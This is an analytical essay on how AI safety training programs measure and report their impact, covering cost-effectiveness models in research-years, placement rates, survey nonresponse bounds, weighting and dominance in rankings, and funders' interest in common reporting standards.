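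The relevance of a topic can change the results even more, because two plausible views of which research matters can lead to estimates of a program's final impact that differ by a factor of 1,000. A 10% chance of moving someone from a useless topic to one rated 100 has the same value as a 1% chance of moving them to one rated 1,000. An evaluator who overrates the topic a course emphasizes can therefore make the course look good even if it rarely changes what people work on.

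*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes the results as "surprisingly stable" when less contentious inputs change. But its test of job prospects varied the chance of a research job by a factor of only about 1.3. Since nobody has measured how much these programs affect that chance, the true figure could easily differ by more.

### Objections to the ability weights and baselines

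The model includes two baselines for comparison with the programs. One is a scientist who receives $500,000 to spend a year studying trojans, which are hidden behaviors that someone has planted in a model. The other is a doctoral student who receives $250,000 to study them for five years. The scientist produces 84 QARYs, or 170 per $1 million, and the student produces 8.7, or 35 per $1 million.

The model counts one year of the scientist's work as 84 QARYs because it treats her as ten times as able as the average researcher and her topic as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Those weights give 100 QARYs, which small adjustments for productivity and timing reduce to 84. The doctoral student gets the same weights for ability and relevance, but she is about half as productive as she will be at her peak, and the model multiplies a student's work by 0.1.

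The arithmetic makes sense, but the comparison assumes that the funded scientist is ten times as able as average. Average ability in the four programs is between 0.9 and 1.1, or 1.5 for the doctoral students in the university group. If the scientist also had average ability, she would produce 17 QARYs per $1 million, slightly fewer than the undergraduate course. Whether CAIS should teach students or pay scientists could depend on whether it can reliably find scientists with ten times the average ability.

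Another reader could not find the tenfold ability weight in the published code, where every ability setting seemed to equal one. A third asked how CAIS had arrived at the differences in ability and which inputs came from program data rather than its own views. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says that most of the assumptions were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought", and that people at CAIS and elsewhere then adjusted them. The modelers did not discuss the inputs for Atlas with its key organizers, who were too busy, and chose optimistic values when they were deeply uncertain.

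The ability weights also leave out much of the variation that makes weighting attractive. Under the model, researchers' ability might differ by several orders of magnitude once their publications are known, but nobody can predict these differences well for students. That assumption seems reasonable for choosing which program to fund next year, but an evaluator judging a course that has already ended would do better to look at what its alumni did.

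### An estimate for AI Safety Camp

A comment thread on Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp shows how quickly an estimate in research years can change. A reader asked how the camp compared with CAIS's programs. Arb's author assumed that each new researcher would cost $30,000 and do 10 years of research, after adjusting for quality and discounting:

10 ÷ $30,000 = 333 QARYs per $1 million

The author thought this was similar to CAIS's estimate for its undergraduate course, but the final figure for the course was 19. The camp's figure of 333 was close to the 340 for stipends.

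Someone familiar with the model replied that 333 was much too high. With a 20% discount, even a researcher who started today and never retired would provide only 5 discounted years, since 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5. The estimate had also ignored the low weight for engineers. Arb's author then assumed 10 actual years of work, which is worth about 4.5 years after discounting, and guessed that half of the new researchers would become scientists. Leaving out the engineers' work entirely gave:

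333 × 0.45 ÷ 2 = 75 QARYs per $1 million

Counting the engineers at CAIS's weight of 0.1 would raise this to about 82. But new researchers don't start immediately, and a three-year delay would roughly halve the figure, to about 38. The camp's revised estimate is higher than the undergraduate course's but well below the university group's.

The cost per researcher matters just as much. At $12,000, the low end of the range in Arb's summary, the camp's figure rises from 75 to about 186. At $187,000, the highest cost calculated from Arb's survey, it falls to about 12. Depending on the cost used, the camp could therefore rank above the university group or below the undergraduate course, even if the assumed quality of its research stays the same.

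The comparison is also incomplete, because the revised estimate assumes that each new scientist has average ability and works on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness. In CAIS's model, accounting for ability and relevance multiplied the results for the four programs by 4 to 9. The same adjustment would raise the camp's estimate from 75 to between 300 and 675. That would be fair if the camp's participants moved into topics that CAIS values as highly, but nobody in the thread checked whether they did.

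### What the weights make visible

A plain conversion rate also uses weights, since it counts every success as 1 and everything else as 0. CAIS's model makes its weights explicit, so a reader who disagrees about the discount rate can change it and see whether she would still fund the same program. This can make the numbers worth calculating even though they are uncertain. Explicit assumptions also helped the exchange over AI Safety Camp, where the critic could identify two specific ones and Arb's author could correct them with a few minutes of arithmetic.

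A precise-looking result can make guesses seem more reliable than they are. CAIS applied the same framework to a $5,200 social event at the NeurIPS conference and estimated that it added 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per $1 million. By that estimate, the event was about 1,500 times as cost-effective as the undergraduate course. A cheap event may well be good value, but a ratio this large is a better reason to check the inputs than to cancel courses.

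QARYs also count only research. The framework gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, and the model for student programs has no career weight for civil servants or operations managers. An introductory course that trained only generalists would score zero, even though some employers find generalists the hardest people to hire.

CAIS suggests that evaluators could set an exchange rate between research years and other kinds of work. Suppose a year spent writing a government's rules for testing AI models is worth one QARY. If a course led three people to take such jobs a year later, and each stayed for five years, they would add about 8 QARYs at CAIS's discount rate, more than the 6.4 that CAIS attributed to its entire undergraduate course. The one-to-one rate is also a guess, but leaving policy work out of the model is equivalent to setting the rate at zero.

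## How the endpoint changes reported rates and program rankings

Few donors or applicants will calculate research years themselves. They are more likely to compare published results, which range from under 10% to 90%. The table below lists the best-known ones from highest to lowest. AI Safety Camp's rate comes from Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, and the other programs published their own. Kairos comes last because it gives a number of people instead of a rate.

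| Program | Result | Who counts as a success | Denominator | Follow-up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% | Has gone on to work in AI safety or security | "Alumni", number not given | Not stated | Not stated |
| MATS, advertisement | 80% | Works directly in AI safety or security | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Varies | Not stated |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | Works or interns on AI safety, or researches it independently | 72 respondents | Varies | Survey with a 46% response rate |
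| Talos | 70% | Has moved into a role contributing to AI policy and safety | 83 alumni | Varies | List of employers |
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 course | 36% | Works roughly full time on AI safety | 342 people with offers | About two years | Survey, public profiles, staff judgment |
| BlueDot Impact, website | 25% | Has landed an "impactful role" | "Graduates", not defined | Six months | Not stated |
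| AI Safety Camp | 5–10% | Has become a researcher and plausibly would not have otherwise | 101 participants | Varies | Outside search of careers and publications |
| Kairos | About 80 people | Has taken a full-time role at a core AI safety organization | Not stated | Varies | AI search, then manual checks |

The order of programs in this table, with LASR Labs first and AI Safety Camp last, mostly reflects how each organization counts successes. For AI Safety Camp, Arb excluded everyone who had published on AI before the camp or had earlier research experience in the area, which left 8 of 101 people (7.9%). No other result in the table has a similar correction. If the camp had counted everyone who has ever written something about AI or AI safety, its rate would be 66%, just behind Talos.

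BlueDot's 2022 course would drop to last place under a rule closer to Arb's. BlueDot credits the course with redirecting 20 people who had not planned a career in AI safety, or 6% of those with offers. The camp's rate was slightly higher, at 7.9%, but the two figures don't show that the camp did better. Arb looked at what people had published before the camp, while BlueDot looked at career plans on application forms, and chance alone could have put the camp's rate between 4% and 15%.

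Costs don't give a clear ranking either, because which program looks cheaper depends on the camp's budget. BlueDot spent about £7,520 per redirected person. If 7.9% of its participants became new researchers, a camp of 100 would spend about $7,600 per new researcher on its lowest proposed budget and $38,000 on its highest. BlueDot's cost falls between the two, since a pound is worth more than a dollar.

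Much of the remaining difference comes from selection. MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants to its summer 2026 round, whereas BlueDot made offers to 76% of applicants in 2022. BlueDot's rate among all applicants was 27%. If 78% of the people with MATS offers ended up in AI safety, MATS's rate among all applicants would be only about 4.5%. By that measure, a course for beginners would look six times as good as one of the field's most prestigious fellowships. That ranking would unfairly penalize MATS for being selective, but sorting the table by rate unfairly favors selective programs.

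Kairos can't be ranked without a total number of participants. Its rate would match BlueDot's 36% if its programs had had about 220 participants, and LASR Labs' 90% if they had had about 90. They have presumably had many more, since SPAR alone expects to accept over 500 people in its latest round, so Kairos's rate would probably look poor next to the others. But Kairos works with students and other newcomers, so a low rate could still be a good result.

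Kairos also believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of its 80 successes. It points out that many of these people had taken part only in its own programs, and it surveys participants before and after. Having joined no other program makes it less likely that two organizations are claiming the same person, but it doesn't show that the person would have stayed out of the field without Kairos.

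### The 90% claim

LASR Labs has published less about how it calculated its result than almost any other program in the table. The 90% appears only in recruitment posts, and LASR Labs had published no impact report at the time of the 2026 audit of 17 programs. The phrase "gone on to work in" suggests the figure includes everyone who has ever had a relevant job, so it might count an alumnus who took a six-month contract and then left the field. "Security" could mean protecting AI models from theft or any kind of computer security.

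The number of alumni also matters. LASR Labs takes only 12 to 16 people at a time, so one person changes a cohort's rate by 6 to 8 points. If 90% means 36 of 40 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%. If it means 36 of the 40 people who answered a survey, and another 40 didn't answer, the rate for all alumni could be as low as 45%.

The claim may still be true. LASR Labs picks small groups for a research program, and most of them may well have been close to a research career already. But an applicant can't tell how much the program contributed, and a donor can't tell whether 90% is better than the 78% from MATS.

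The audit found this pattern elsewhere. The highest rates tended to appear in recruitment posts and donation appeals, while programs that published proper reports gave more modest figures along with their limitations. Some organizations also gave different placement rates on different pages. The auditor thought this was innocent, since old pages stay online after staff update a figure. But a program's rank can then depend on which of its pages you read.

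### What missing replies can hide

The 78% from MATS comes from a survey that 72 alumni answered, about 56 of whom were in AI safety. The 46% response rate implies that MATS had about 157 alumni at the time, so roughly 85 didn't answer. The rate for all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36% (56 out of 157), if none of those 85 were in AI safety, to 90%, if all of them were.

The same calculation works for any survey. If r is the response rate and p is the share of respondents who count as successes, then:

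Lowest possible rate = r × p

Highest possible rate = r × p + (1 − r)

The gap between the two is 1 − r, the share of people who didn't reply. It doesn't shrink as a program grows, so a survey of 10,000 alumni with a 46% response rate would have the same 54-point gap.

The floor of 36% is level with BlueDot's rate for everyone who received an offer. In one respect this is a fairer comparison than 78% against 36%, because BlueDot also counted people it knew nothing about as failures. But the floor is a bound, not an estimate. It would be the true rate only if every one of the 85 silent alumni worked outside AI safety, which is very hard to believe of people who had been through a selective research fellowship. Other assumptions give quite different results:

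| Share of silent alumni in AI safety | Rate for all MATS alumni |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 39%, half the rate among respondents | 57% |
| 78%, the same rate as respondents | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

Alumni with disappointing careers are probably less likely to reply, so the 78% rate can't be assumed to hold for all alumni, and the true rate may well be lower. Even at the 57% floor, MATS would be well ahead of BlueDot's 2022 course on this outcome.

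Four of the 24 people who answered Arb's survey called AI Safety Camp pivotal, but 225 participants did not answer, so the survey barely narrows down the share among all participants, which could be anywhere from 1.6% to 92%. Everyone who completed ARENA answered its last-day survey, so its rates for that group don't need such a range. Talos's rate depends on which alumni are counted. If its network of "over 100" alumni were exactly 100 people, and Talos had left 17 of them out of its count, the rate could be anywhere from 58% to 75%.

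An evaluator can narrow the range by looking people up. Suppose she searched for the 85 silent MATS alumni and found clear evidence of what 60 of them were doing, with 30 of those in AI safety. The lowest possible rate would rise to 55% (86 of 157) and the highest would fall to 71% (111 of 157), shrinking the gap from 54 points to 16. The search would take perhaps a few days.

People also leave individual questions blank. In analyzing its 2025 alumni survey, MATS treated a missing answer as a no, so an alumnus who skipped the funding question counted as not having received any funding. This lowers the reported rates, while the absence of less successful alumni from the survey probably raises them. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

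### Two courses that can both claim first place

Complete data would not remove every disagreement. Suppose two courses have 100 participants each, and staff know what happened to all of them. Course X is a technical bootcamp costing $200,000, and course Y is an evening course for professionals costing $50,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume nobody has both a safety job and adjacent work.

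| Outcome | Course X | Course Y |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to a further program | 60 | 30 |
| Published research | 15 | 4 |
| Has a paid AI safety job | 10 | 8 |
| Already had one when the course began | 6 | 1 |
| Does adjacent work | 3 | 14 |

The organizers of X could advertise twice as many applicants, almost four times as many authors and a quarter more safety jobs. All of that would be true. But the organizers of Y could find at least as many true claims in the same data:

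| What a donor compares | Course X | Course Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety jobs | 10 | 8 | X |
| Safety jobs and adjacent work | 13 | 22 | Y |
| Safety jobs, minus the baseline | 4 | 7 | Y |
| Cost per applicant to a further program | $3,333 | $1,667 | Y |
| Cost per published author | $13,333 | $12,500 | Y |
| Cost per safety job | $20,000 | $6,250 | Y |
| Cost per safety job, minus the baseline | $50,000 | $7,143 | Y |

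Course Y ranks above course X if the donor counts adjacent work, subtracts the baseline or divides by cost. Y's lead is narrow only on the count of published authors, where one more author at X would make the two courses tie.

A donor who wants to count both kinds of work has to decide how much each is worth. Let w be the value of one safety job, measured in adjacent jobs. Ignoring cost and the baseline for the moment, X is worth 10w + 3 and Y is worth 8w + 14. X comes out ahead if:

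10w + 3 > 8w + 14

2w > 11

w > 5.5

So X ranks above Y only if a safety job is worth more than 5.5 adjacent jobs. A donor could reasonably believe this if they think general AI policy work does almost nothing about serious risks. A donor who thinks a well-placed official matters about as much as a researcher would choose Y.

Donors can use this break-even weight to check whether a disagreement about the value of a safety job affects which program they should prefer. If one donor thinks a safety job is worth two adjacent jobs and another thinks it is worth four, both should prefer Y. Their preferences should differ only if one of them puts the figure above 5.5.

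This weight is sensitive to small changes because it depends on a difference of only two safety jobs. If X had placed one more person in a safety job and Y one fewer, X would win whenever a safety job was worth more than 2.75 adjacent jobs. A change of one in the opposite direction for each course would leave both with nine safety jobs, and no weight would put X ahead. Chance can easily cause changes of that size. If the two courses had long-run rates of 10% and 8%, and each ran again with 100 new participants, Y would place more people in safety jobs than X about 27% of the time.

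Counting published authors as another outcome also changes the threshold. If each author is worth v adjacent jobs, X wins when 2w + 11v > 11. When v is 1, X wins however little a safety job is worth. But the donor might then count some people twice, since several of X's authors may also be among the 10 with jobs.

Subtracting the baseline leaves X with 4 new safety jobs and 3 new adjacent jobs, compared with 7 and 14 for Y, if all the adjacent jobs are new. Y has more of both, so it ranks higher for any positive weight w.

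With $200,000, a donor could run X once or Y four times. If every round of Y went as well as the one above, four rounds would produce 120 applicants to further programs, 16 authors, 32 people in safety jobs and 56 in adjacent work, so Y would do better than X on all four outcomes. That assumes there are 400 suitable people who want to take Y and enough vacancies for them. It also leaves out participants' time, and 400 people give up many more evenings than 100 people do.

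### When a ranking survives every weighting

Y's win over four rounds illustrates a general rule. If you score programs by multiplying each outcome by a positive weight and adding the results, one program beats another under every set of weights only if it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one, a condition economists call dominance.

The rule follows from looking at the difference between the two scores:

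Difference = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

Here a and b are the results of programs A and B on each outcome, and every weight w is positive. If A is at least as good as B on every outcome and better on at least one, no term is negative and at least one is positive, so A ranks higher whatever the weights. If A is worse on even one outcome, a large enough weight on that outcome would rank B higher.

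Results from two pairs of MATS cohorts illustrate the rule. Each figure is the share of respondents to the 2025 alumni survey who reported that outcome.

| Outcome | Cohort 4.0 | Cohort 7.0 | Cohort 6.0 | Cohort 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Published | 70% | 70% | 64% | 83% |
| Had a paper at a top conference | 30% | 30% | 36% | 50% |
| Received funding | 90% | 30% | 45% | 83% |
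| Works at an AI safety organization | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Works at a frontier lab | 80% | 80% | 91% | 67% |

Cohorts 4.0 and 7.0 tie on three of the five outcomes. On the other two, cohort 4.0 had six more people who had received funding, and cohort 7.0 had one more person working at an AI safety organization. Cohort 7.0 therefore ranks higher only if one such job counts for more than funding for six people. Cohort 4.0 may lead on funding because its members had longer to apply for grants.

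Cohort 6.1 matches or beats 6.0 on the first four outcomes, so anyone who cares only about those should rank 6.1 higher. The comparison changes if jobs at frontier labs count as successes, because 6.0 had more of them. Someone who thinks such jobs do harm would give them a negative weight, and 6.1 would lead by even more. To use the rule, people therefore have to agree on which outcomes are good, but not on how good they are.

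The figures are too weak to rank the real cohorts, because each had only 10 to 12 respondents and their answers about employers are hard to reconcile.

Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of outcomes grows. If each outcome were an independent coin toss between two programs, one program would dominate half the time with two outcomes and an eighth of the time with four. Real outcomes tend to rise and fall together, so dominance is more likely than these figures suggest, but a donor who insists on a ranking that holds under every weighting will often get none. It usually makes more sense to ask whether a ranking holds over the range of weights that people defend, as it did for the two donors, one of whom valued a safety job at two adjacent jobs and the other at four.

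Nobody can apply either test to the programs in the first table, because no two of them report the same set of outcomes over the same period.

### ML4Good's assessment

ML4Good says the impact assessment it released after the audit gives the survey's response rate, extrapolates to nonrespondents, reports a fully loaded cost per outcome and puts its caveats next to the headline figure. That is more than most programs in the table provide.

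ML4Good also fixed its outcome definitions before it sent the alumni survey. This is a weaker safeguard than fixing them before a cohort begins, because staff often hear about alumni's new jobs long before any survey and may already know which definition would give a high rate. ML4Good acknowledges that it has not yet fixed its definitions that early.

Extrapolating to alumni who didn't reply gives a single estimate instead of the range given by the bounds, but it requires an assumption about those alumni. One common method assumes they resemble the people who replied only after several reminders. Suppose a program has 200 alumni. Eighty reply to the first email, and 32 of them (40%) have safety jobs. Another 40 reply after reminders, and 10 of them (25%) have safety jobs. The rate among respondents is 35%. If the remaining 80 resemble the late repliers, 20 of them have safety jobs too, and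 the overall rate is 31%. The bounds for the same survey are 21% and 61%. A careful report would give all three results, because readers may doubt that alumni who never replied resemble those who replied late.

A high response rate makes the choice of method less important. ML4Good asks applicants to commit to completing surveys after the bootcamp, which takes almost no effort and probably helps. But the program can't force anyone to reply, and people may feel less bound by the promise two years later.

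Using the fully loaded cost matters because the cost of running one course leaves out much of what an organization spends. ML4Good has put the average budget of a bootcamp at about €30,000 for some 20 participants, or €1,500 each. Each safety job would cost €6,000 if a quarter of participants went on to one, and €15,000 if a tenth did. But ML4Good has employed two full-time staff while running 12 bootcamps in a year. If central costs came to €120,000 and the bootcamp budgets did not include them, each bootcamp would cost €40,000. The cost per job would then rise by a third, to €8,000 or €20,000.

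Attendance also changes the cost per participant. One bootcamp planned for 30 participants, had 26 and cost about €40,000, which is about €1,333 per planned place or €1,538 per attendee. Comparing one program's cost per planned place with another's cost per attendee will make the first program look cheaper than it is.

### A funder's interest in common standards

Comparable results would help funders choose between programs. In 2026, Coefficient Giving invited proposals from organizations that help people move into high-impact careers. Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports that the funder received 474 applications, reviewed 111 of them in more detail and awarded about $13 million to 28 organizations. The grants cover global health, animal welfare and climate change as well as catastrophic risks, so most have little to do with AI safety.

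The most common grants went to career-advising and fellowship programs linked to effective altruism, in countries such as Sweden, France and Poland. Coefficient Giving judged these by how many high-impact career transitions they could produce for their budget. That is a conversion count divided by cost, so the definition of a transition can have a large effect on the result. Here is what courses X and Y could report:

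| What counts as a transition | X, per $100,000 | Y, per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety jobs | 5 | 16 |
| Safety jobs, minus the baseline | 2 | 14 |
| Safety jobs and adjacent work | 6.5 | 44 |

If X used the broadest definition and Y subtracted its baseline, Y would look about twice as good as X. If they swapped definitions, Y would look 22 times as good. Y ranks higher either way because it costs much less, but differing definitions could easily reverse the ranking of two courses with similar costs. A grantmaker can avoid this by recounting every applicant's results under one definition, which is realistic for a few finalists but much harder for 111 applicants.

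Coefficient Giving "saw a wide range" in how applicants monitor their outcomes and is considering an internal project to help set and share clearer standards. It estimates that each dollar it granted will create about $5,500 of social benefit, based on about 85% of the recommended grants, but calls its estimates early and uncertain. That caution seems justified if grantees measure their results in such different ways.

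Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had already raised the idea of common standards after an earlier request for proposals, for organizations that encourage effective giving. It said it had seen a wide range of methods for estimating counterfactual impact and was considering an internal project on clearer standards. Coefficient Giving's *Going bigger* dates that request to 2025. A year later, after another 474 applications, Coefficient Giving was still considering the project.

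Even if the project goes ahead, it may not cover AI safety courses. The team that ran the careers round works on effective giving and careers, while Kairos thanks a different team, which works on global catastrophic risks, for its $50 million grant. That grant is nearly four times the size of the whole careers round, so a standard that applied only to the careers team's grantees would leave out much of the money spent on AI safety training.

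Even without a general standard, a funder can fund an effort to measure a program's long-term effects. One of the careers grants does this for the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in the governments of low- and middle-income countries. Coefficient Giving could add similar funding to its grants for AI safety courses, whose staff often lack both the time and the training to follow alumni for years.

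### Shared tracking and Talent Commons

Even under a shared standard, each program would collect its own data and judge its own alumni. One evaluator could instead apply the same rule to every program. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* comes closest to this, since Christopher Clay classified alumni of nine fellowships himself. His definition of AI safety work was informal, but using it for all nine may still give a fairer comparison than nine careful definitions that differ. He also suggested checking what share of alumni still work in AI safety one, two and three years after their fellowship. That would replace "varies" in the follow-up column with the same intervals for every program.

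Talent Commons, the shared database of participants that Kairos is building, could make such checks routine. Its main purpose is recruitment, so employers would search it to fill vacancies. Kairos is testing it with several fieldbuilding organizations in the United States and expects to add many more. Besides impact tracking, Kairos hopes to add a single application form for several research programs.

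The form could be as valuable to evaluators as the tracking. If applicants described their current work the same way for every program, the programs would have comparable baselines. The form would also record who applied to several programs and which ones accepted them, which would help evaluators spot double counting.

People in the database can view their profile, add to it, or opt out at any time. These rules are good for recruitment, but they can inflate a course's measured success rate, because people who stop looking for safety jobs have the least reason to stay in the database. Suppose 100 people take a course and 20 of them find safety jobs. If 40 of the other 80 later opt out, the success rate among those who remain is 20 out of 60, or 33%, although the true rate is 20%.

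Participants should keep the right to leave, so the course should record how many do. Suppose 100 people started, 40 have since opted out, and 20 of the remaining 60 succeeded. The course would report a success rate of 33%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many of the 40 also succeeded. Unless the course also reports how many opted out, readers would take 33% as the rate for everyone who started.

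Kairos would also have a conflict of interest if it used Talent Commons to evaluate programs, because its own would be among them. It could reduce the conflict by having an outside evaluator classify people's jobs without seeing which program they had attended. Even then, the programs that shared their data might look better on average than the field as a whole, because programs with poor results have more to lose from joining a common measure.
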